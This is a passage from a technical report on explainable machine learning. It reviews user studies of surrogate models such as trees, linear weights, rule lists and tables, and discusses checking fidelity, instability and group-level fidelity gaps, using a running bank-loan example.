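In the main experiment, 340 people recruited online each made 40 predictions and then tried to change the output for 40 inputs. One group used the tree, one used the weights, and one used a mixture. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the linear models had three or six non-zero weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose the inputs so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them. They hid the surrogate in some trials to test what people remembered, and showed the network's output after each prediction.

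Another 300 people failed a comprehension test at the start and did not take part. The results therefore describe only the half who passed, and a bank can't screen its applicants with such a test.

People who could see the tree matched the network's output 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. When they had to remember the tree, both figures fell to 63.9%, against 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wine, people who remembered the weights did better than people who remembered the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). For mushrooms, people who could see the weights did worse than people who could see the tree (65.6% against 78.7%).

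If people relied only on the surrogate, the formula above implies that they applied the mushroom tree correctly about 86% of the time and the mushroom weights about 70%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree had an advantage because it was slightly smaller than the wine tree and because the mushroom data were less linear. The second reason is less convincing than it sounds, because the linear model had the same 90% agreement with the network on the inputs people saw.

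### Changing the output is harder

For wine, people managed to change the network's output in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the surrogates.

These figures combine the readers' mistakes with the surrogates' own errors. Readers had to change one feature by as little as possible, which moves an input just past the surrogate's boundary, where the network's output may not have changed yet. Agreement on 90% of the original inputs is weak evidence of agreement on these altered ones. In the researchers' simulation, described below, simulated readers who moved a wine across one of the tree's thresholds changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. The results improved when the change was larger than the surrogate required.

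So even an analyst who reads the surrogate perfectly should query the black box before telling applicants what to change.

### A model of the reader

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a program that simulates a person using either surrogate. It has a memory, rules for carrying out each strategy, and a controller that chooses between strategies.

The memory stores each weight as one item. For a tree, it stores the feature, the threshold and the branches of each node separately. The strength of an item is

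$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j \Delta t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time since the item's $j$th use, $m$ counts mismatches with what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The person remembers the item if its strength exceeds a personal threshold. Ignoring noise and mismatches, and measuring time in seconds, an item last used 100 seconds ago has a strength of $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$. A further use 25 seconds ago raises this to $\ln 0.3 = -1.2$.

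This may be why trees are harder to remember. A reader who forgets one threshold may not be able to continue along the path, but someone who remembers only the sign of a weight can often still guess the output by using the other weights.

When CoXAM uses weights to predict an output, the clarity of the case depends on how far the contributions cancel out:

$$e = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i\right|}{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}.$$

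The lower $e$ is, the slower and less reliable the decision. If we count the loan model's threshold as a contribution of −17, borrower B's contributions are 55, −45, 6 and −17. They add up to −1, while their sizes add up to 123, so $e$ is less than 0.01. For borrower A, $e$ is 43/97, or 0.44. B is therefore hard to classify by reading the weights, although a reader of the tree needs only one question.

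The controller chooses the strategy with the highest value of $U - \gamma T$, where $U$ is the probability of success, $T$ is the expected time and $\gamma$ is the weight given to each second. With a wine surrogate shown, CoXAM was right 75.5% of the time in 11.2 seconds using feature attribution, and 72.1% of the time in 8.7 seconds tracing the tree. The tree is the better choice for anyone willing to give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second.

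CoXAM uses this trade-off to explain how people behaved in the combined condition, where it mostly traced the tree. But the times are weak evidence that trees are faster to read, because they were not measured in people and depend partly on the assumptions that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two.

Despite its name, the combined condition showed either the tree or the weights, chosen at random, in each trial with an explanation, so nobody could check one against the other. An analyst can't learn from this study whether printing both on one page would help.

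CoXAM's average accuracy in the prediction task closely followed the participants', with a correlation of 0.91 across 12 conditions and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For changing outputs, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. The researchers had tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers in the same trials, so these figures show that it can describe such readers. New readers would be a harder test. The researchers recommend using CoXAM to find likely problems before a user study, not to replace one.

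### A large tree against a short rule list

The wine and mushroom results differ, and so do the results of earlier comparisons. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite one experiment in which rules improved people's predictions, a broader one in which LIME's weights helped more, and a large one in which people found decision trees easier to follow than logistic regression.

Bastani and colleagues compared two surrogates made of conditions in a study of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Both surrogates imitated the random forest for diabetes risk. One was a 31-node tree built by the researchers' own sampling algorithm, and the other was a much shorter rule list from another program. The students answered five questions about each. For one question, they had to identify which group of patients a stop-smoking programme should target, which meant finding the part of the surrogate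 where smoking made a difference.

The students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the rule list, and the difference was significant (p = 0.02 in a paired test with 46 samples). They had particular trouble with a question about patients taking arthritis medication, for whom only the first three lines of the rule list mattered. Only 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. The loan rule list has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

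The p-value accounts for chance differences between students, but the study used only one tree and one list for the diabetes forest, so the result is weaker evidence about trees and lists in general. Bastani and colleagues also had to adapt the answer options to each surrogate. In a second test, which compared a 15-node tree with a rule set for the pole-balancing controller, the difference was not significant.

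Bastani and colleagues then checked whether correct readings of the surrogates were also true of the black box. Of the four diabetes questions they could check, the tree gave the right answer to all four and the rule list to three. Four questions are too few to compare fidelity, but the check is useful because an analyst can apply it to the questions that people will ask.

### The same rules as a table

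It is possible to make a surrogate easier to read without changing what it computes. This is the loan tree written as a decision table:

| Debt | Income | Years in job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | any | any | refuse |
| below 40% | 40,000 or more | any | approve |
| below 40% | below 40,000 | 5 or more | approve |
| below 40% | below 40,000 | less than 5 | refuse |

Every applicant matches exactly one row, so the order of the rows does not matter. Each feature has its own column, which makes the rows easy to compare.

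*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified inputs, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, response time and confidence, and the students voted them the easiest to use.

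None of the later studies described here repeated the comparison with tables. Bastani and colleagues' result supports the more general point that layout affects how well people can read the same kind of conditions. Since converting a small tree to a table does not reduce fidelity, an analyst can easily try both on a few readers. Large trees are less suitable for conversion because each leaf becomes a row and each feature a column, even if most rows use only a few features.

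### What slows people down in a tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the shape of a tree while keeping the subject and style of drawing the same. Their survey had 98 questions, and 69 people answered at least part of it. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, and had three to 11 leaves. These are the results for the four main tasks:

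| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Find what must change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Changing an output was harder than predicting one, as in the later study of wine and mushrooms. It also took longer, partly because of the number of clicks the task needed. At these rates, a person would need about 23 minutes to work out by hand what 50 refused applicants should change, and would get about six of them wrong, not counting the surrogate's own errors.

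The depth of the deepest leaf that a reader needed to answer the question mattered most. In the classification task, increasing this depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. The total number of leaves also mattered, mainly for nontrivial questions. It had more influence when readers had to search the whole tree for an unusual property than when they could follow one path.

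A large tree can be quick to read for most applicants if the common cases end near the top. Suppose a tree has four leaves, and 70% of applicants reach one after one question, 20% after two and 10% after three. The average is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4 questions, while a balanced tree with four leaves always takes two. The uneven tree saves no work for an auditor who has to read every branch. One of the measures that Piltaver and colleagues propose adds up the depths of the leaves, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights are the shares of inputs that reach each leaf, the result is the average number of questions.

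Negated statements made people less accurate and slowed them more than extra depth, leaves or branches did. "Debt below 40%" is therefore better than "not (debt of 40% or more)".

How the program drew the tree also mattered. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a coloured diagram to plain text by an average of 2.31, a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. These are opinions rather than test results, but they suggest another possible reason for Bastani and colleagues' result. Their students saw the tree as a diagram and the rule list as code, and although they all knew how to program, the diagram may have helped.

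### Is a smaller surrogate easier to read?

Piltaver and colleagues compared several measures of 11 of their trees with how hard people found the trees to understand. The number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average rating, far above the 0.57 for depth. So within one model family and over a small range of sizes, counting leaves is a reasonable way to predict how hard people will say a tree is to understand.

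Accuracy is less closely tied to size than response time is. Piltaver and colleagues found that more leaves increased response time but had little effect on the number of correct answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues measured only accuracy and found that size had no significant effect on it. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, since Bin Rawshan's participants may have taken longer with the larger surrogates. Both studies used only sizes that most people can manage, so neither shows at what size readers start to make many more mistakes.

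Size can be misleading when comparing surrogates from different model families. The short rule list had fewer rules than the 31-node tree had nodes, but people understood the list less well. Reader tests are therefore a better basis for choosing between families.

The computer scientist Alex Freitas objected to using size as the only measure of comprehensibility. Size doesn't reflect what a model's parts mean, so a tree with sensible conditions gets the same score as an equally large tree with baffling ones. It also doesn't reflect how much of the model a reader needs for a particular prediction, which prompted Piltaver and colleagues to study the depth of the leaf. And users may reject a very small model because it seems too simple for the problem.

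### Whether people believe a rule

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, separate this last issue from understanding. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Anyone can apply a rule that predicts a high quality of life in cities where at least one music record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations are based, but people found it less plausible than one that predicts the same for cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics.

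To test whether people prefer short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues generated 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, films and the quality of life in cities. The rules in each pair covered a similar number of examples, and usually one was longer than the other. Online workers rated on a five-point scale which rule was more plausible. The workers knew enough to understand the rules, but usually not enough to know whether they were true.

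Across all the experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains slightly preferred longer ones. An extra condition may have seemed like extra evidence, even when it didn't make the rule more accurate.

This experiment shows that people's approval is a poor test of a surrogate. An analyst who adds conditions until a rule sounds convincing may make the rule harder to apply without making it more faithful. The experiment didn't measure how well people could apply the rules, so it doesn't show that longer rules are as easy to use as shorter ones.

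Choosing the more plausible surrogate can also hide a problem in the black box. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree classified some patients as low risk if they had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection, which has no known link with diabetes. The same pattern was present in the forest and in the data, although it looked like a mistake in the surrogate. A physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might have received advice that lowered their risk. A more plausible tree without this branch would have been less useful.

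### Conclusions that the explanation doesn't support

People can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Half saw explanations of a logistic regression and half of a decision tree, both of which predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Neither model was a surrogate for a black box, so no fidelity was lost.

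Each person saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a chart of feature importance, a map of how the output changed with two of the features, and a counterfactual. For each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to check only one of the statements, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer". For instance, the importance chart ranked glucose highest but did not show whether more glucose raised or lowered the risk.

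The last column below is an estimate from the study's regression coefficients, except for the counterfactual, where Xuan and colleagues give the figure.

| Explanation | Correct when the answer was there | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

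Guessing among the three options would give 33%. The map and the importance chart were the easiest to understand, but people were especially likely to read too much into them. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart or the model itself were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

Logistic regression and the tree did not differ significantly on statements that people could check. But people who saw explanations of logistic regression were significantly better at recognising what was missing. The coefficient corresponds to about 31% correct answers, compared with 24% for the tree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people draw more unsupported conclusions from a model that seems simple. Another possible reason is that their tree used three features and the logistic regression seven, so the study can't separate the effect of model type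 from that of size.

One common mistake with trees was to treat the root feature as the most important. Debt is at the root of the loan tree, but this alone doesn't establish that debt affects more decisions than income. A short note next to the tree could prevent this mistake.

The low scores may exaggerate the problem. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to half of the questions, but people chose it less than a quarter of the time, perhaps because they expected a test to have definite answers. But a refused applicant who receives an official explanation might also expect definite answers.

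Readers of a surrogate can also wrongly assume that whatever is true of the surrogate is true of the black box. Xuan and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility, so their results don't measure it.

### Experts, larger models and visible errors

Few participants in these studies were experts, and most of those experts specialised in data analysis. Piltaver and colleagues included 19 data-mining experts, who found the unusual property in the tree 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the students. A loan officer may know less about trees than these experts but much more about loans, and could notice a strange threshold that they would miss. None of the studies tested people with this combination of knowledge.

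The models were also small. The largest was Bastani and colleagues' tree, with 31 nodes, and the wine and mushroom surrogates had six features. Some of the surrogates that imitated their black boxes best in earlier experiments were far larger, such as the stroke surrogates with a median of 128 terms. These studies also did not test model-based trees, where a reader has to follow a path and then add up weights.

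Finally, none of these studies tested whether people read a surrogate more carefully if it comes with its error rates. A loan officer who traced every path correctly in the bank's tree with 97% fidelity would still tell 20 of the 50 refused applicants that the model had approved them. Printing "the black box refuses 2% of the people in this leaf" beside an "approve" leaf would be accurate, but it might reassure the officer when they should query the black box.

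## Checking a surrogate that has high fidelity

A surrogate with a fidelity of 98% can still give the wrong reasons for a black box's outputs, because very different rules can produce the same outputs on nearly every input that an analyst has tested. Mairhöfer and colleagues state the assumption behind most uses of a surrogate, which is that people can interpret it in place of the black box if the two are similar enough. That assumption is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the black box's outputs.

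### Two features that nearly always agree

Suppose the bank records whether each applicant was born in the country and whether they have lived there for the past ten years. The two answers match for 98% of applicants. The black box approves exactly those born in the country, while the surrogate approves exactly those who have lived there for the past ten years.

The two models agree on 980 of 1,000 applicants and disagree on all 20 for whom the features differ. Fidelity is 98% overall and zero on those 20. Kappa is also high, at about 0.96 if half of the applicants were born in the country. But anyone who reads the surrogate will conclude that the bank has a residence rule, when it discriminates by birthplace.

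A program given both features and all 1,000 applicants would choose birthplace, because it matches every output. In a sample of 50, however, there is a 36% chance that the two features never differ, which would leave the program no basis for choosing between them. The analyst may also have left birthplace out of the surrogate, perhaps because it seemed improper to use.

The analyst can test the surrogate by querying both models with inputs that separate the correlated features. They change only an applicant's birthplace, then restore it and change only the residence. One applicant is enough in this example. Most real classifiers combine many features, so changing one often doesn't change the output, and the analyst would need to try several hundred applicants and compare how often each model's output changes. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the most strongly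 correlated pairs and those where the difference matters legally.

On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, the surrogate's fidelity would be only 50%. Some people born in the country have lived abroad, so there are real inputs that separate these two features. Other pairs of features may have no such inputs. For example, nobody aged 25 has spent 20 years in a job. The analyst can still query the black box about an invented person like this, but only to find out which feature it uses.

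### Checking one explanation with another

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. The DFKI catalogue describes a common way to compare the features a surrogate relies on with those the black box relies on. The analyst applies the same attribution method to both models, takes the top few features from each, and averages the overlap across inputs. If the top three are debt, income and years in the job for the black box, but debt, years in the job and age for the surrogate, the overlap is two out of three.

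This is somewhat circular, because an analyst who doubts one explanation of the black box is checking it against another. Dembinsky and colleagues note that explanations have no ground truth for comparison, and that people can't confidently tell whether an odd explanation comes from a faulty method or a faulty model. Attribution methods also give conflicting results. On a heart disease dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that two methods ranked the same ten features in the same order, while LIME ranked the features differently.

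The result of the check can depend on the attribution method. In the birthplace example, a method that changes one feature at a time gives all the credit to birthplace in the black box and to residence in the surrogate, so the two models' top features never match. A method that changes the two features together, as they occur in the data, gives them similar credit in each model, so the attributions look almost identical.

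Changing the input directly avoids part of the circularity, although someone still has to decide which changes to try. If the analyst changes a feature and the black box's output changes, that is a fact about the black box that doesn't depend on the choice of explanation method. The analyst can also take a counterfactual from the surrogate and query the black box with it to see whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts.

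### Language models that agree on answers but not on reasons

Researchers at Meta used direct changes of this kind in *Surrogate Fidelity* to find out whether people can learn about a closed language model, which they can only query, by studying an open one whose weights are available. The open models are not surrogates in the usual sense, because nobody trained them to imitate the closed models and having a language model's weights doesn't make it readable. The study is still a useful test of whether matching outputs imply matching reasons.

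The study compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds that a model gave to "true" over "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They measured agreement between two models by the squared correlation, which is one if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's.

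| What they compared | Median agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting a single word | 0.168 |
| Attention (open models only) | 0.904 |

All 55 pairs of models agreed less on the effects of deleting a sentence than on predictions. Random variation between runs explains almost none of this difference, because agreement of at least 0.913 was possible despite that variation.

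Similar predictions did not imply similar attributions, and neither did similar attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it processes it. The open models' attention was very similar, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (a median of 0.002). Part of the reason is that attention has no sign, and it did explain about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects.

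The gap between agreement on predictions (0.718) and agreement on attributions (0.451) is somewhat misleading, though, because much of the agreement on predictions was only about whether the answer was true or false. Among questions whose correct answer was "false", agreement was 0.407 on predictions and 0.429 on attributions. Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on attributions, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Prediction fidelity is therefore a good way to pick the best of several surrogates, but it doesn't establish that the best one makes its predictions for the right reasons.

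The researchers also examined when an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, could explain GPT-4o. In the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence of the passage, that sentence was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. But when a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the most influential sentences in that same third matched only 40% to 49% of the time. A surrogate that doesn't share an error is therefore a poor guide to its cause, and errors are often what people most want explained.

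### Equally faithful surrogates that disagree

The six loan surrogates at the start matched the same eight outputs but differed on whether a high income can make up for high debt. An analyst who had fitted only one of them would not have noticed the difference.

Even within one model family, refitting can produce a different explanation. A slightly different sample may change a split near the top of a tree, and with it everything below. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, fitted 100 trees to the same random forest on simulated data. The trees varied in structure with up to 10,000 generated inputs per split, but all had the same structure with up to a million. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly improved with the extra inputs, so fidelity alone would not have revealed the instability.

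Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extended the check to any surrogate family. Suppose one candidate has a lower average error than another by $d$, and the difference between their errors on individual inputs has variance $\sigma^2$. Then a fresh sample of the same size will favour the same candidate with probability of at least $1-\alpha$ if the sample size satisfies

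$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for $\alpha = 5\%$. For example, let two trees disagree with the black box on 5% and 5.5% of inputs, with exactly one of them wrong on 4% of inputs. The variance is then about 0.04, and the analyst needs about 8,700 inputs. If the trees' error rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, the number rises to about 216,000. With more than two candidates, the method adds up the probabilities that each rival would win on a new sample, and generates more inputs until the total is small enough.

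This was tested on two medical datasets, with a fixed random forest as the black box for each. The surrogates were trees with up to three levels, rule lists with up to three rules, and short formulas. Each fit was repeated 100 times with newly generated inputs, and two surrogates counted as the same if they used the same features in the same structure, even if their numbers differed. The table gives the share of fits with the most common structure.

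| Data and surrogate | 1,000 inputs | Up to 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography, tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography, rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography, formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer, tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer, rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer, formula | 48% | 95% |

The breast cancer trees were probably so unstable because the radius, perimeter and area of a cell nucleus measure nearly the same thing, and a tree could use one in place of another. For the mammography rule lists, a majority vote among the fits from 1,000 inputs would have picked the wrong structure. The most common list in those fits made up just 1% of the fits from larger samples, where the most common list had the same three rules in a different order.

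A larger sample makes the choice of surrogate repeatable, but it doesn't make the alternatives less faithful. If 216,000 inputs establish that one tree is better by 0.1 percentage points, the other still imitates the classifier almost equally well and explains it differently. Close alternatives are therefore worth keeping and comparing to find what they have in common.

### Reporting what the good models share

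*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a rule that an analyst should make only statements on which all models with good performance agree. The paper applies the rule to models trained on true values, but an analyst can apply it to surrogates by setting a minimum fidelity.

Their example has four features. The true formula treats the first two, which are correlated, the same way and doesn't use the fourth. They trained five neural networks, all with small errors, and calculated the features' importance at a point where the first two had equal values. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, reversed that order. Averaging the rankings would put the second feature on top, although the formula treats the two the same. All five networks ranked the first two features above the third, and the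 third above the fourth, so the explanation should keep those rankings and leave the first two unranked relative to each other.

In all six loan surrogates, a higher income or more years in the job never turns an approval into a refusal, and more debt never turns a refusal into an approval. The analyst can report this as a shared finding and query the black box to find out whether income can make up for high debt.

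Different families can also be compared by the features they use. In the mammography experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that trees, rule lists and formulas selected similar features, and they listed an irregular shape, a spiculated (spiky) margin and an age of 60 or over. However, the most common formula doesn't include the spiculated margin, so the most common surrogates of the three families share only the other two of these features.

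Surrogates can also share a mistake. If everyone in the training sample lives where they were born, all the surrogates may use residence even though the black box uses birthplace. A statement that holds across all the surrogates therefore still needs to be checked by querying the black box directly before anyone relies on it.

The bootstrap checks stability without new queries to the black box. The analyst draws random samples with replacement from the recorded input-output pairs, refits the surrogate to each sample and measures how much the surrogate varies. *φ-Table* reports this variation for a linear surrogate's coefficients, along with the surrogate's fidelity. However, it selects the features first and keeps them fixed in every refit. To check whether another sample would have led to different features, the analyst has to repeat the selection for each sample too.

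The bank may also retrain its black box. The analyst should then repeat the checks, even if the new version is as accurate as the old one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that models with similar performance could have noticeably different attributions, and that different random starting weights tended to cause the most variation.

### Errors concentrated in one group

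Suppose the bank has 500 applicants from each of two groups. The black box approves 450 from the first group and 400 from the second, a difference of 10 percentage points. A surrogate matches every output except that it also approves 30 people from the second group whom the black box rejects. Its fidelity is 97% overall, but 100% for the first group and 94% for the second. Its approval rates differ by only four points, which understates the disparity by more than half.

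Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the difference between a surrogate's approval gap and the black box's equals the difference between the two groups' average signed errors. If the 30 errors in the second group had been 15 wrong approvals and 15 wrong refusals, fidelity there would still be 94%, but the 10-point gap would remain. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their number.

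The researchers measured fidelity for each group using LIME, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), additive models and small trees. This table shows how many percentage points below average the fidelity was for the worst-served group when the black box was a neural network.

| Prediction task and groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
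| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

No family of surrogate models always had the most even fidelity across groups. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. The group with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average, so it must have made up about two thirds of the people, which means it was the men. An analyst who checks fidelity only for minorities could miss such a gap.

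SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its attributions then add up to the black box's output by construction. With fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Shortening an explanation can therefore reduce its fidelity more for some groups than for others.

Attempts to reduce the gaps had mixed results. For LIME, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted a first model, gave more weight to the examples it got wrong, and fitted a second one. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. For trees, they balanced the groups in the training data, which made little difference in most cases. They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations, and found that larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. They took their assumptions about human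 behaviour from studies of a different task, so the simulation is weak evidence about real officers.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) investigated the causes by simulating data with known flaws and using LIME to explain models trained on it. For neural networks, the gap between groups reached 27.6 percentage points when a feature's relation to the outcome differed strongly between the groups. It was at most 4.5 points when the training data lacked part of one group's range, and 1.6 when one group was small or a relevant feature was missing. Gaps were generally smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear surrogates can imitate it more easily. On the income data, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of men and women and still found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points. Collecting more data about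 a small group may therefore not be enough if the black box treats that group in a more complicated way.

In these comparisons, the groups also differ in other respects, such as their jobs. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) avoids this problem for text classifiers by using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". It compares the explanations' faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes. An analyst with tabular data can do something similar by changing only the recorded sex, although this leaves correlated features unchanged.

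Small groups also make the figures uncertain, as with the bank's 50 refusals, but querying more inputs that resemble the group's members can help.

### Who should choose, and what they should disclose

Whoever chooses the surrogate can choose one that makes the black box look better than it is. *SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, warns that the black box's owner could use explanations to hide unfair decisions. The bank should therefore not be the only one to choose the surrogate that others use to judge its classifier. An auditor with no stake in the result could choose it, or at least fit a second one from another model family. If the bank has to choose alone, it can commit to the model family, the size limit and the tests before it fits any surrogate.

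The bank or the auditor should then disclose how many surrogates they tried, and describe any that were about as faithful as the one they chose but gave a conflicting account. They should also publish the surrogate's fidelity for each group, the number of people in the group, the direction of the errors, and the results of the queries that separated correlated features. They should state which version of the black box these results apply to, and which statements about it have been confirmed by querying it directly. Letting outsiders query the black box would be better still, because they could test inputs that neither the bank nor its auditor had thought of.

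## Comparing the candidates and choosing one, or none

Suppose two people want a surrogate for the bank's classifier. An auditor wants to know which features matter, and a loan officer wants to tell refused applicants what would have changed the decision. An analyst can choose between the surrogate families in six steps:

1. Write down the questions, who will ask them and which inputs they concern.
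2. Set a minimum fidelity on those inputs.
3. Fit several families at several sizes, and drop every surrogate below the minimum.
4. Within each family, drop any surrogate if a smaller one has higher fidelity.
5. Give the rest to people like the intended readers. Measure how long they take to answer the questions and how often their answers are true of the black box.
6. Choose a surrogate for each question, then test it again on new inputs and new readers.

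The earlier formula for readers' mistakes gives a rough minimum fidelity for step 2. If readers need to predict the black box's output correctly 80% of the time, and they apply a small surrogate correctly 95% of the time, the surrogate's fidelity has to be at least about 83%, because 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.05 is about 0.80.

Step 4 can use size because it only compares leaves with leaves or rules with rules, and it is also the easy part. Sabbatini and Calegari note in *Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Evaluation Metrics* (2023) that the choice is trivial when one candidate is at least as good as the others on every criterion, and that the main challenge is choosing when none is. Step 6 is needed because the winner's score is usually partly due to luck.

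A surrogate must be rebuilt for each new version of the black box, and readers spend time on it every time they use it to answer a question. If five extra hours of fitting save readers 25 seconds per answer, the time saved equals the extra fitting time after 720 answers. Fewer answers are enough to justify the fitting if an hour of computing costs less than an hour of a loan officer's time.

### Six candidates and two questions

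The numbers in this example are invented. The black box uses 20 features, and the analyst tests the surrogates on 2,000 applicants, of whom the black box refuses 400. The minimum balanced fidelity is 85%. Step 4 eliminates a tree with 20 leaves and 86% fidelity because a tree with eight leaves reaches 87%. Six surrogates remain, and 20 readers use each one to answer ten questions of each type.

For the auditor's question, readers see two features and say which one affects more of the black box's decisions. The analyst finds the right answer by taking each feature in turn, giving each applicant another applicant's value for it, and counting how many outputs change. For the loan officer's question, readers see a refused applicant and suggest a change that would lead to approval. The analyst then queries the black box to check the suggestion.

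| Surrogate | Size | Balanced fidelity | Which feature matters more? | What would have changed this refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear model | 8 weights | 88% | 78% correct, 10 s | 48% correct, 40 s |
| Small tree | 8 leaves | 87% | 65%, 25 s | 66%, 20 s |
| Large tree | 60 leaves | 94% | 58%, 90 s | 70%, 45 s |
| Rule list | 9 rules | 90% | 60%, 35 s | 58%, 50 s |
| Model-based tree | 3 leaves, 15 weights | 93% | 75%, 40 s | 62%, 70 s |
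| Additive model with interactions | 8 curves, 2 surfaces | 95% | 92%, 20 s | 50%, 90 s |

For the auditor, the additive model is the most accurate surrogate and the second fastest. The linear model takes half the time but gives many more wrong answers. An auditor who asks a few such questions a year won't mind the extra ten seconds, so the additive model is the better choice.

For the loan officer, the additive model is the slowest of the six and hardly better than the worst in correctness. The small tree beats everything except the large tree on both time and correctness, although it has the lowest fidelity in the table.

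The choice between the two trees is less clear. With 200 answers for each, the 95% interval for the difference in correctness extends about nine percentage points either side of the estimate, so a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The analyst would need about 1,000 answers per tree to detect a gap that small, and more if some readers are much better than others.

However, the loan officer should query the black box before passing on any suggestion, because about a third are wrong with either tree. If a suggestion fails, the officer can try another. Assuming every attempt has the same chance of success, finding a working suggestion takes an average of 20/0.66 = 30 seconds of reading with the small tree and 45/0.70 = 64 seconds with the large one. The small tree is therefore better if the officer can query the black box.

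The result could differ again if a program searched the surrogate for the smallest change. Reading time would no longer matter, and the additive model might do best because it imitates the classifier most closely. The analyst would have to test this separately, since high fidelity on real applicants doesn't guarantee that the computed changes work.

The auditor and the loan officer can use different surrogates, but the analyst should then look for cases where the two surrogates' explanations conflict. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting disagreements between local and global surrogates, and it makes sense to do the same for two global ones. They also suggest adding readable summaries to a surrogate that has to be complex, so the auditor could start with a one-page list of the additive model's main effects.

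If a simple surrogate fits poorly, Yao and colleagues suggest constraints such as monotonicity, which forces a feature's effect to go in one direction. Constraining income this way would be a mistake if the auditor wanted to know whether a higher income ever hurts an applicant, because the constraint would determine the surrogate's answer regardless of how the black box treats income.

### Why there is no common unit

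Plotting fidelity against a single complexity score for each surrogate is not a reliable way to choose, because the score would rank the surrogates in the same order for every question, while the time readers need can rank them differently. In the invented example, readers answer the auditor's question in 25 seconds with the small tree and 20 seconds with the additive model, but they answer the loan officer's question in 20 seconds with the tree and 90 seconds with the additive model.

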